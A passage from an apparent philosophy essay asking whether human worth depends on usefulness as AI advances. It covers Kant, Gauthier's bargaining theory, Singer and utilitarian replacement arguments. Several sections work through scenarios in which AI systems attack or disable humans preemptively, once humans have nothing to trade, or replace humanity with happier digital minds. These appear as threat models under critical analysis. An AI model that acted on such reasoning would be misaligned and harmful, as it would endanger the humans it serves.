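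Arendt finds a similar distinction in John Locke. A table's own worth changes only if the table itself changes, for instance if someone saws off a leg, but its market value can change because something else becomes cheaper or scarcer.

Ralf Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that dignity is a status rather than a value. It would be a mistake to treat it as an enormous quantity of value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if every rational being had infinite value, our world would be the best one possible simply because it contains some, and Kant denied that it is the best. Citizenship is also a status, and a country that strips one person of it does not make up for that by naturalising two others. If dignity works like this, creating a billion admirable machines would not compensate for violating the dignity of one human being.

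### Hiring a plumber

Kant's rule is that we should always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. *Never Merely as a Means* stresses that the rule allows us to use people as means. A customer who hires a plumber uses her to stop a leak, and she uses him to pay her rent. Each knows what the other wants and agrees to it. He would treat her merely as a means if he promised her £200 without intending to pay, because she could not share his aim of getting her work for nothing. He would also do so if he locked her in until she finished.

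A person's agreement does not always settle whether someone is just using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes a rich person who offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She may understand the offer and accept it freely, but many people would still say he was just using her.

The rule against treating people merely as means does less to protect people nobody has a use for. If customers stop calling a plumber because a robot now mends their pipes, they are not treating her merely as a means, because they are not using her at all. Violence can also be used against people without treating them as means. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, an usher shoves a spectator aside to reach a child who is about to fall from a balcony, and some would say the usher treats the spectator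 as an obstacle rather than a means. Similarly, an AI that drove people off their land to build on it would be treating them as obstacles.

Kant says that attacks on people's freedom and property use them merely as means, which seems to stretch the phrase. But his rule also requires treating people as ends, and anyone who drives people from their homes fails to do that.

It also covers neglect, though less firmly. Kant imagines a prosperous man who harms nobody and helps nobody. He says humanity could survive if everyone lived this way, but treating others fully as ends requires us to make their aims our own as far as we can. He regards this duty as wide, so we have some choice about whom to help and how much. The unemployed plumber therefore has a strong claim not to be robbed or killed and a vaguer claim to support. Under theories that limit justice to people who can cooperate, she might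 have no claim of justice to support.

Kant forbids using people merely as means, without exception. Some philosophers would allow an exception to save a million people from nuclear war. Advocates of AI succession would usually have a weaker case for an exception, because their purpose would be to create new beings, not to rescue anyone.

### Valued for a history

The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation could be valuable for its own sake, even though it may be physically much like other pens of its time. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that the usual contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value combines two separate distinctions. Final and instrumental value differ in whether a thing is valuable as an end or as a means. Intrinsic and extrinsic value differ in whether a thing's value comes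 from its own properties or from its relations to other things. Lincoln's pen would have final value that is extrinsic, as would a grandmother's ring that someone keeps only because it was hers.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000), in *A distinction in value*, apply to persons as well as things the idea that final value, the value something has for its own sake, can depend on its relations to other things. If final value came only from a being's own properties, an AI that was cleverer, kinder and happier than a human would presumably have more of it, and a perfect copy of your daughter would be worth exactly as much as your daughter. But parents can recognize that another child is more gifted and still refuse to exchange their own, because they value their child partly for their shared history. One might value humanity in the same way.

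Some critics reply that the connection has the value, and the pen or the person is only part of it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen hold instead that any value in the situation that includes a thing and its relations comes from the thing.

History is a poor basis for equal worth. Lincoln's pen is special because other pens lack its history, and some people's histories are more distinguished than others'. Value that depends on a thing's relations can also depend on its usefulness. Korsgaard allows that we value some luxurious instruments, perhaps an enamelled frying pan, for their own sakes on condition that they are useful. A defender of the worth claim could treat people the same way, cherishing them for their own sakes but only while they are useful. Ruling this out requires showing both that people have final value and that they keep it when they stop being useful.

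The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) points out that something can have value that isn't instrumental and still matter only as part of something larger. We care about a note in a melody for the melody's sake, for example, even though the note isn't a tool for producing the melody. Someone might similarly see humanity as a fine early passage in the history of intelligence and be content for it to end.

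### Who has equal worth, and why?

People who believe in equal worth have based it on rational agency (the ability to act for reasons), sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad), being human, or being created by God. These grounds give different results in hard cases. The table adds usefulness for comparison.

| Ground of worth | A newborn | A person with profound cognitive disability | A conscious AI |
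|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agency | Not yet | Perhaps never | Yes, if it can act for reasons |
| Sentience | Yes | Yes, if conscious | Yes, if its experiences can feel good or bad |
| Being human | Yes | Yes | No |
| Creation by God | Yes | Yes | Depends on the theology |
| Usefulness | Not yet | Perhaps never | Yes, but so would an unconscious machine |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes it as the commonsense view that infants and cognitively impaired people have full moral status, and a higher moral status than most animals. It also concludes that no existing theory fully explains why these people have full moral status and most animals don't.

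Kant based a person's worth on rational agency, and he applied this to "every rational being", not only to humans. His account therefore covers some possible AIs more easily than it covers babies. One can reply that a newborn will be able to reason one day, but people don't usually get the rights that come with a status before they reach it. A medical student, for example, cannot write prescriptions yet. The reply also doesn't cover someone who will never be able to reason.

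The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes theories that give people with severe cognitive disabilities full moral status "by courtesy" or "by proxy", for example because others care about them. This protects them for the wrong reason. According to *Moral Status*, a being has moral status only if we have obligations to treat it in certain ways for its own sake. Our obligations about paintings and cars are for the sake of people. If we spare a disabled child only because her parents would grieve, we are protecting her for their sake, as we would protect their car.

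Nearly all humans are sentient, but so are mice. If worth comes from sentience, then either a mouse has the same worth as a child or worth depends on how rich a creature's experience is. Basing worth on rational agency raises the same problem, since some people reason better than others. If worth rose with intelligence or depth of feeling, the rule that places humans above mice could one day place an AI above humans.

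John Rawls, the American political philosopher, suggested how worth could be equal even if it depends on a capacity that some have more of than others. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, though some are nearer the centre. Likewise, everyone who has enough of the relevant capacity could have equal worth, and a more capable AI would have no more worth than anyone else. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises a problem for this view, which is that its defenders have to say where the threshold lies and why a small difference in capacity there matters so much.

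If being human is what gives someone worth, then newborns and disabled people have it, as most people think they should. But it is hard to say why biology should matter. If a visitor from another planet could joke, grieve and fear death, it would be absurd to deny her any worth because of her DNA. Being human might still be enough for full worth, even if it isn't necessary. One argument for this appeals to what is normal for a kind of creature. Never being able to speak is a misfortune for a child but not for a dog, so the child belongs among speaking beings in a way that the dog doesn't. Whether belonging to a kind can matter this much morally is disputed.

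Others would exclude AI because people build it for a purpose. *Moral patienthood*, an encyclopedia article, lists the idea that a being deserves to be treated as an end if nobody designed it to serve a purpose. But parents have sometimes conceived a child partly to provide bone marrow for a sick sibling, and the child is worth no less for that, so a being's worth doesn't seem to depend on why it was made.

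None of these grounds handles every case well, but usefulness does worse than the others. If usefulness determined worth, a forklift could be worth more than a baby, and each person's worth would rise through childhood and fall in old age. Hardly anyone believes their own worth changes that way.

### Singer's challenge

The utilitarian philosopher and animal advocate Peter Singer uses the hard cases to argue against giving all humans a special status. He argues that animals share every capacity that all humans have, and that any capacity unique to humans, such as planning for the distant future, is missing in some humans. Placing every human above every animal therefore requires an appeal to species, which Singer compares to racism. He would give equal weight to equal interests, so a newborn's pain would count as much as a professor's. But he thinks killing is usually worse when the victim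 understands that she has a future, which newborns do not.

Harriet McBryde Johnson, a disability rights lawyer with a muscle-wasting disease, debated Singer at Princeton in 2002. Johnson (2003) describes his view in *Unspeakable Conversations* and notes drily that she is not supposed to feel threatened by it. By her account, Singer thought it would have been better to give her parents the option of killing her as a baby. He would give other parents of similar babies the same option, to avoid suffering and to satisfy their reasonable wish for a different kind of child.

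Singer's premises concern the welfare of the child and of other people, not usefulness, so refuting the worth claim leaves his argument standing.

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has profound cognitive disabilities, rejects Singer's assumption that a person's moral status must rest on her individual capacities. Kittay argues that every human being is some mother's child. Someone had to care for each of us before we could do anything, and we cannot respect that care while treating the child who receives it as less than a person. Kittay also accuses philosophers of comparing people like Sesha to animals without knowing them. Sesha cannot speak, but she loves music and responds warmly to the people around her.

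Singer's defenders can answer that many people love their dogs, and that a relationship gives reasons mainly to those in it. But Kittay's point doesn't depend on present affection, since even an orphan whom nobody loves was somebody's child. Her argument better explains why humans owe one another this recognition than why an outsider who was never anyone's child, such as an AI, should give it.

Johnson strongly disputed Singer's factual claim that disabled people are "worse off", according to The American Prospect's obituary, *Harriet McBryde Johnson, R.I.P*. She also campaigned against charity telethons for portraying disabled people as miserable and waiting for a cure. The blog post *Confronting Professor Singer* quotes her answer to his theory: "the muck and mess and undeniable reality of disabled lives well lived".

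This is a strong reply on Singer's own terms, because a utilitarian who misjudges how well people's lives go will reach the wrong conclusion. Doctors and parents deciding about a newborn may be especially likely to misjudge how well the child's life would go if they have never known an adult with the same condition. But Johnson's evidence supports the case for protecting people whose lives go well, and it gives a utilitarian no reason to protect a baby whose life really would contain little except pain. It also comes from someone who could argue her own case. Someone who thinks even the most wretched life has equal worth needs a reason that does not depend on welfare.

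### Worth that nobody has to earn

Pope Leo XIV offers such a reason in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), a letter of papal teaching on AI. Paragraphs 50 to 53 reject the idea that people must earn their worth, on the ground that God created humanity in his own image. If that is true, a newborn who has achieved nothing has the same worth as anyone else, and nobody becomes worth less by falling ill or losing a job. The encyclical also defends the dignity of work, which is consistent with this view because work can matter to people without being the source of their worth.

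People who do not believe in God cannot appeal to this basis for human worth. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, Edward Harcourt agrees with the Pope that human beings have a special dignity but argues that it needs no theological foundation. He worries that people who reject the theology will think the only alternative is to see humans as machines, and will then wonder what place we deserve beside more powerful machines.

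Harcourt draws on the philosopher Cora Diamond, who observed that we object to eating people even when they have already died and no killing is needed, because we do not see people as food. We also give one another names rather than numbers, and we treat the dead with solemnity although their intelligence has gone. Diamond calls these habits "modes of response". They do not depend on cleverness, and Harcourt describes a person with dementia as "a tragedy, not a technical failure". He thinks these habits are part of our biology and come before all religions and moral theories, which can only be attempts to put them into words.

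Harcourt describes accurately how people treat those they recognise as fellow humans, and his account includes newborns and disabled people without any test of ability. It is less clear that the account justifies treating them this way. Hostility to strangers may be part of our biology too, and people have often withheld names and decent burial from those they despised. Harcourt admits that hostile ideologies can weaken the recognition he describes. The fact that most people respond differently is not enough to show that those ideologies are wrong rather than merely unusual.

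Harcourt's own opening example also suggests that our responses can extend beyond humans. At a robot half marathon in Beijing, crowds cheered a winner that felt neither pride nor exhaustion. Harcourt could reply that cheering is superficial and that deeper responses depend on vulnerable bodies and on knowing that we were all born and will die. A conscious AI might not share those things, but it might still suffer.

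### Value to whom?

Harcourt speaks of our specialness "to one another", and some philosophers think all value is like this. On their view, nothing is simply valuable, only valuable to someone. This could mean that a thing has value only if somebody values it, or only if it is good for somebody. The philosopher Krister Bykvist's example of happy egrets in a world with nobody to welcome their happiness shows the difference. Their happiness is good for the egrets, so it meets the second condition, but it may have no value if value requires a valuer.

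If value is always value to someone, advocates of AI succession can't defend replacing humans as good for the universe. They have to say who would be better off, which might be the machines if they were conscious. G. E. Moore, the early twentieth-century philosopher, thought instead that things could be good even in complete isolation. If he was right, a universe of machines might contain more goodness than one with people in it, and people who objected would merely be biased towards themselves.

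The version that requires a valuer also has bad implications for humans. An old man nobody cares about would have value only to himself, and a newborn nobody wanted might have none. On this view, a powerful AI or its owners could place no value on people without overlooking anything.

The version that requires only a beneficiary avoids this, because neglect is bad for the newborn whether or not anyone minds. But that alone doesn't give anyone else a reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that good health is good for a villain, but that we may still deny that his being healthy is a good thing. Moving from "this is bad for her" to "everyone has a reason to prevent it" requires the claim that she matters, which the rival grounds of equal worth are meant to supply.

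The beneficiary version also gives clearer grounds for condemning some ways humanity could end than others. If someone killed everyone, the victims would lose the rest of their lives. If people instead lived long, happy lives and freely chose not to have children, it would be hard to name anyone for whom this was bad, except those who had hoped humanity would continue.

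## Must people contribute to be owed protection?

Philosophers dispute what makes people equal in worth, and some have tried to explain duties without relying on equal worth. One such theory, justice as mutual advantage, doesn't require anyone to believe that other people matter. Its defenders hope to show that even a completely selfish person has reason to respect those she can gain from cooperating with. This theory is the most careful version of the idea that people must be useful to have a claim on anyone.

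### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that we have rules of justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises, only because they are useful. They no longer bind us when they stop being useful. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking who owns it. In a golden age when the rivers flowed with wine and milk, nobody would need rules about property.

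Hume then imagines a species living among us that is rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us, however badly we treated it. He thinks the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

If protection is owed only to those with bargaining power, weak beings are excluded even if they are useful. They might make excellent servants, but we could take their labour by force. Being useful gives someone bargaining power only if they can withhold what they offer.

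Hume says that animals are plainly in this position. He adds that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine" that they were in it too, and that Europeans then abandoned both justice and humanity. Hume's wording suggests that he thought the Europeans were wrong. But on his theory, their error was to overestimate the gap in power. If the gap had been as wide as they imagined, taking the land would have been cruel but not unjust.

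### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier developed this kind of reasoning into a full theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Economists usually define rationality as pursuing one's own interests as effectively as possible, which makes it hard to see how limiting that pursuit could be rational. Gauthier's answer starts from situations in which everyone does worse by pursuing their own interests directly than by agreeing to hold back. Margaret Moore explains that his bargainers are self-interested and "non-tuist", meaning they take no interest in the interests of the people they deal with.

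Suppose Ada and Ben own neighbouring farms. Ada can grow ten tonnes of grain a year alone and Ben can grow four. If they maintain an irrigation ditch together, they can grow twenty in total, a gain of six. Neither will accept less than they could get alone, so Ada can claim at most sixteen tonnes and Ben at most ten.

Gauthier measures each person's concession as a fraction:

(most they could claim − what they receive) / (most they could claim − what they would have without a deal)

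He thinks rational bargainers would make the largest of these fractions as small as possible. Here that means splitting the gain equally, so Ada gets thirteen tonnes and Ben gets seven. Both concessions are then one half, (16 − 13) / (16 − 10) for Ada and (10 − 7) / (10 − 4) for Ben. The deal divides only the gain, so Ben remains much poorer than Ada.

Either could still cheat at harvest by taking all the extra grain and a tonne of the other's. If both intend to cheat, they never maintain the ditch. The table lists Ada's grain first.

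| | Ben keeps the deal | Ben cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ada keeps the deal | 13, 7 | 9, 11 |
| Ada cheats | 17, 3 | 10, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, they get ten and four instead of thirteen and seven.

Gauthier's solution is that Ada should become a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep theirs. He assumes that people can often tell who is trustworthy. Suppose Ben always trusts an honest Ada and detects a dishonest one with probability q. Dishonesty then gets her 10q + 17(1 − q) tonnes on average, which is less than the thirteen she gets by being honest if q is above 4/7. So Ada does better by being honest if Ben is a reasonably good judge of character.

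Critics reply that even if it is rational to become trustworthy, it may not be rational to keep a promise once the other side has done its part. Gauthier also wants people to follow rules they would have agreed to in an imaginary negotiation, and it's unclear why a selfish person should honour an agreement she never made. Even if he can answer these objections, his theory still has trouble with people who have nothing to offer.

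### When Ben has nothing to add

Suppose Ada buys machines that gradually take over Ben's work on the ditch. If Ben's help adds s tonnes, the agreement leaves her with 10 + s/2 tonnes. Her reason to cooperate shrinks as s falls and disappears when s reaches zero.

That alone would only return Ben to his original four tonnes. But Ada may also want his land. Suppose her machines could grow the same four tonnes on it, and driving Ben off and keeping him away would use up the equivalent of two tonnes a year. She would then have twelve tonnes.

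| Tonnes that Ben's help adds | Ada's grain if she keeps the deal | Ada's grain if she takes Ben's land |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 0 | 10 | 12 |

If c is the cost of taking the land, Ada has no selfish reason to take it as long as s/2 + c is at least four. So Ben might be safe even if he added nothing, as long as a rifle and several loyal brothers raised c to five. If he can neither help nor resist, he is like Hume's creatures, and Ada's self-interest does not protect him.

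Gauthier tries to prevent this with a rule he adapts from John Locke, which forbids a person to better their position by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. The rule would stop Ada from taking the land. But Gauthier's reason for following it is that people won't willingly cooperate with someone who has robbed them, and Ada no longer needs Ben's cooperation. Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

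Even when the theory protects Ben, its reason is odd. If his help adds six tonnes and Ada drives him out anyway, her mistake under the theory is that she ends up a tonne poorer. Most people would think what she did to Ben mattered more. Gauthier's defenders can answer that the theory is meant to persuade someone who doesn't care about Ben and will listen only to arguments about grain. That is a fair answer, and it makes the theory worth considering for any powerful agent that might lack sympathy.

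### People the bargain leaves out

The political philosopher Brian Barry, who popularised the name "justice as mutual advantage", objected that the theory withholds justice from those who most need it. He gave particular attention to future generations. People alive in 2200 can do nothing for us or to us, so under this theory it would not be unjust to bury waste that will poison them. Gauthier replied that generations overlap, so we bargain with our children, who will bargain with theirs. His reply works for harms that each generation would notice and object to. But if the waste stays sealed for two centuries, several generations could pass it on at no loss to themselves.

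In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that social contract theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. Only people who can negotiate can make the rules, but they could also make rules for the benefit of people and animals who can't take part. Gauthier's bargainers have no reason to do this for anyone who offers them nothing.

Nussbaum makes a similar complaint about Rawls. His imaginary negotiators are fairer because they don't know their own place in society, but they do know they will be able to cooperate throughout their lives. Animals face a similar problem, because a contract that rational agents make out of self-interest seems to give moral standing only to rational agents, according to *Contractualism on animals*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes.

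Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, corrects one version of this objection. Small children and comatose patients cannot consent to an agreement, but that doesn't by itself exclude them from theories like Gauthier's, where the agreement is purely hypothetical. The difficulty about contribution remains, because a comatose patient could have nothing to offer even if someone else negotiated for them.

Eva Kittay, in *Love's Labor* (1999), points out that the theory also fails carers. A woman who looks after her severely disabled daughter all day has little time to earn money, and she can't threaten to stop providing care, because her daughter would suffer. She bargains from a weak position, although she is capable and works hard. Kittay proposes a different kind of reciprocity, named after the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. The mother need not repay the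 doula, because help can pass from one person to the next.

### Can the theory protect dependants?

One reply is that protecting the helpless is a form of insurance. People who can work now could have a stroke tomorrow, so they have a reason to support a rule that protects anyone who becomes unable to work. This is a good argument for covering accidents and old age, but a weaker one for covering people born with severe disabilities, because the adults agreeing to the rule already know they weren't born with such disabilities, though they might want cover for future children.

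If AI systems became the stronger party, they would have little reason to protect humans as insurance for themselves, since no AI risks becoming human. The closest equivalent is the risk of becoming outdated. An AI that expected newer systems to overtake it might want a rule that the strong spare the weak. But AI systems could limit that rule to outdated AIs. It would also work only if newer systems kept honouring it after the older ones could no longer enforce it.

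Dependants might also be protected indirectly, by people who care about them. Ada may feel nothing for Ben but love her disabled son, and she can refuse any agreement that leaves him out. This is consistent with Gauthier's assumptions, because her son is not the person she is bargaining with. Indirect protection covers most dependants, but not an orphan whom nobody loves.

If humans as a whole became the weaker party, parents would have no more bargaining power than their children. Indirect protection would then require someone on the stronger side to care about humans. That could be an AI, or a few people who still controlled powerful AI systems.

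Hume and Gauthier can also say that justice is only part of morality, and that compassion may require us to protect people to whom we owe no justice. This is their strongest reply if a whole species becomes weak, because it does not depend on what the species can offer or threaten. On this view, it would be wrong to starve people or drive them from their homes.

But compassion gives the weaker party no right to demand anything, and it moves only those who feel it. Hume himself described Europeans in America abandoning compassion as well as justice. Kindness to individuals also doesn't guarantee that their species will continue. Devoted cat owners still have their cats neutered, and a kind AI might look after every living human while deciding that no more should be born.

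### Would AI persons have reason to respect us?

Whether or not present AI systems are rational in Hume's sense, they have much the same legal position as his creatures. An AI system's owners can alter or delete it, and it holds nothing except by permission. If AI became far more powerful than humans, humans could be in that position instead.

In *Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome*, Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris (2016) consider whether superintelligent AI persons would have reason to respect us. They doubt we can safely assume that the prudential and ethical reasons humans have for tolerating one another would also hold between humans and AI, or between humans and intelligent aliens, though the assumption seems natural. An AI person's nature might differ so radically from ours that the two could not live peacefully in the same place.

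Their title refers to Shylock, the Jewish moneylender in Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*. He defends Jews by saying that they bleed when pricked, as Christians do, and that they will take revenge when wronged. Neither point would necessarily help humans, because an AI with copies of itself on several continents might have nothing comparable to bleeding, and humans might be too weak to take revenge.

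But a radical difference in nature could also make peace easier. Two species that need the same food and land have more to fight over than two that need different things. They can also trade if one can easily give up something the other values highly.

### Giving AI rights to protect humans

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) bases a legal proposal on this possibility. The proposal concerns AI systems of very roughly human ability that can plan ahead and whose goals conflict with ours. The law now treats such a system as property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner has reason to delete or retrain it and can call on the state for help. An AI that foresees this has reason to disable humans first, which gives humans who foresee that still more reason to attack.

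In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans and AIs each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. As with Ada and Ben, each side does better by attacking whatever the other side does, so both attack. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters here.

A law against deleting AIs might not keep the peace, even if AIs obeyed in return for this protection while humans continued to exploit their work. The arrangement would have to give AIs more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting back and humans more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone. This is possible if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have only 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law, because they would lose whatever AIs gained from it.

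Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Corporations already have such rights, without anyone having to decide whether they are conscious. An AI with these rights could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each trade gives each side a payoff of three, 1,667 trades give each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would. A contract not to attack would be useless, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, and the prospect of more trades gives both sides a reason to keep the peace.

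Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has this effect among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports the general mechanism, but it comes from groups that could hurt each other and both had something to sell.

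Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that the peace also depends on neither side knowing which trade will be the last. Suppose both sides knew that humans would have nothing left to sell after the ten-thousandth trade. The AIs would have reason to attack then, so humans would have reason to attack one trade earlier, and the AIs one trade before that. Repeating this reasoning leads back to an attack today. People could therefore be in danger long before they became useless, because both sides could foresee when that would happen.

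Salib and Goldstein's simple model also leaves out discounting, though both sides may value later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed to make peace better than attacking. This is true if the discount is very small, but if each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, and attacking would yield more. With billions of trades a year, the discount on each would be tiny, so discounting matters mainly if trade is slow or likely to break down.

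Whether humans would still have anything to sell depends partly on what AIs are short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than humans at every task. If it is short of chips, it might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it can use all its computing power to look for primes. Humans don't need advanced chips to live, so employing them takes few chips away from the search. But if the AI is short of energy, it does better to let humans starve, because they use energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein concede that once humans have neither useful labour nor resources to trade, AI rights will no longer protect them.

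Humans might still be safe if attacking them would bring heavy losses. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the world's resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would automatically destroy resources AIs wanted if humans were defeated. It would serve the same purpose as Ben's rifle, even if humans were not useful at all. It would fail against an AI that could win quickly and with few losses before anyone set it off, though Salib and Goldstein stress that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful.

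## Does utilitarianism favour replacing humans?

Ben, the farmer whose neighbour no longer needs him, gets little from a theory of justice based on bargaining. Utilitarians would treat him better, because they count his welfare whether or not he is useful. His usefulness matters to them only for its effects on others. If he enjoyed playing the fiddle and taught children to play, they would count the children's pleasure as well as his own. If a machine taught the children just as well, Ben would no longer be useful, but his own pleasure would still count in full.

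Usefulness becomes more important when there isn't enough of something to go round, because saving one person may then save others too.

### Who gets the kidney machine?

In 1960 the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner devised a tube that stayed in the forearm of a patient with kidney failure, so that a machine could clean the patient's blood twice a week for years. The treatment cost $15,000 a year, and the city's new centre could take ten patients. In *Life* magazine, Alexander (1962) described the seven citizens who chose the patients: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

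Doctors first ruled out anyone who was medically unsuitable. On their advice, the committee also excluded children and people over 45. It accepted only residents of Washington, because the state's taxpayers had funded the research. It then weighed each candidate's sex, marital status, dependants, income, wealth, education, emotional stability and job, including "past performance and future potential".

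The members helped Alexander reconstruct a meeting at which they had two places for five people. The housewife favoured a chemist and an accountant because she thought they had the most to offer society. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church. The labour leader thought a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker who had six children.

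*Questions of Life and Death* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that later scrutiny showed middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of being chosen. It quotes a law review's verdict that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". The minister, John Darrah, said the members were never conscious of a bias but would of course lean that way, given who they were. They had chosen not to learn the candidates' names. When a man they had rejected as too old turned up with his lawyer to plead for his life, they were so shaken that they accepted him. Selection became unnecessary after 1972, when Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, to people with kidney failure.

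A utilitarian could share the committee's concern for the aircraft worker's six children, since the children's welfare counts too. But nobody could reliably predict how much good a chemist would do over a lifetime, and the members' guesses favoured people like themselves. *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* (2020) rejects most rules based on social worth for similar reasons. Such rules are hard to apply fairly, and powerful people can easily exploit them to claim priority. The paper makes a possible exception for workers in critical services.

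Many emergency plans make that exception. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of Covid-19 guidelines, found three that gave clinical staff priority for intensive care. Suppose a nurse with Covid would recover in a week and could then keep three other patients alive. Treating her first saves four people instead of one. She goes first because of the patients she can save, so one can accept her priority without believing that her life is worth more than theirs. Her job is also easy to verify, and her priority ends with the emergency. The Seattle committee, by contrast, had to judge a person's whole life, and the people it turned away gained nothing from the choice.

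Interviews with Canadians support this explanation. Participants in *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens* (2024) moderately accepted giving exposed health workers priority because they might go on to save others, but had little enthusiasm for doing so out of gratitude. *On value compatibility* (2025), however, counts reciprocity as one reason to give such workers vaccines early, a policy with much broader consensus.

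A narrow skill can be hard to distinguish from general social worth. A doctor who has just survived intensive care may be too weak to work before the emergency ends, and someone who looks after sick relatives may do as much good as someone who maintains the power supply. One protocol in *Simulating crisis triage* (2026) therefore gives health workers no priority, warning that appeals to instrumental value let in judgements of social worth. *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds* (2015) points out that medical criteria can be just as unfair, since a patient may have a poor prognosis through bad luck. That is true, but a prognosis at least concerns how much the treatment would help the patient herself.

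Utilitarians can't, in principle, rule out considering a patient's usefulness to society when deciding whom to save. In *What if some patients are more "important" than others?*, Lavazza and Garasic (2022) imagine Franklin Roosevelt needing a ventilator during the Second World War but not meeting the hospital's criteria for one. They accept that a strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, could justify taking a ventilator from another patient to give to him. They would instead let another patient volunteer to give one up. Even the strict consequentialist would count the other patient's death as a loss, however little use that patient was to others.

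### The cup and the drink

Total utilitarians want the largest sum of welfare, no matter whose welfare it is. They can increase it by making existing people happier or by creating more happy people. The philosopher Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), objected that this treats individuals as mere receptacles. He compared them to cups that hold sweet or bitter drinks. On this view, only the drink has value, so nothing of value is lost if someone breaks one cup and fills another just as full.

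Peter Singer accepted a similar view about animals that are not aware of themselves as having a future. McMahan (2025) sets out the reasoning in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*. Painlessly killing such an animal is bad because it prevents the pleasure the animal would have had. But if it is bad to create a miserable being, it seems good to create a happy one. So a farmer who painlessly kills a contented hen can make up for it by raising another at least as contented. Singer later accepted that the same must hold for newborn babies, who are no more self-aware than the hen.

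Peter Singer tried to exempt self-aware people from replacement, on the ground that they want to go on living and creating a new life does not satisfy that desire. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's desires can outweigh my desire to live, newly created desires should be able to outweigh it too. Singer replied that creating a desire is like taking on a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt, which is why nobody makes himself thirsty in order to drink.

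McMahan finds this reply untenable. If satisfying a desire only made up for the harm of creating it, no life could be better than neutral, and it would be wrong to have children whose desires might go unmet. Singer avoided that result by adding that pleasure has value whether or not anyone desires it. But if the pleasure in a new life can outweigh that life's own frustrated desires, the pleasure in enough new lives can outweigh one existing person's desire to live. McMahan thinks people are irreplaceable in practice because there are moral constraints against killing them, but no pure utilitarian can accept such constraints as basic.

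Suppose a fixed supply of land and energy could support either 10 humans with a welfare of 50 each or 1,000 digital minds with a welfare of 60 each. Total welfare would be 500 with the humans and 60,000 with the digital minds, so someone who wants to maximise total welfare would choose the digital minds. Someone who wants to maximise average welfare would also choose them, by 60 to 50. Neither comparison depends on whether the humans are useful.

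Most of the difference in the totals comes from the number of digital minds. If each had a life barely worth living, with a welfare of only 1, their total would still be 1,000, compared with 500 for the humans. This is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) gives a version in which a hundred trillion barely contented AIs outweigh a billion humans with deeply fulfilling lives.

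Some utilitarians avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by subtracting a critical level from each individual's welfare before adding up the total. This counts against replacing humans with a crowd of barely contented minds, but not against replacing them with a crowd of minds happier than they are. If the critical level is 10, ten humans with a welfare of 50 each score 10 × 40 = 400, while 1,000 digital minds with a welfare of 1 each score 1,000 × −9 = −9,000. If those digital minds had a welfare of 60 each, they would score 1,000 × 50 = 50,000.

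### Shiller's case for stepping aside

A rule against killing wouldn't save humanity either, if people could be replaced simply by not having children. The philosopher Derek Shiller recommends this. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
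2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
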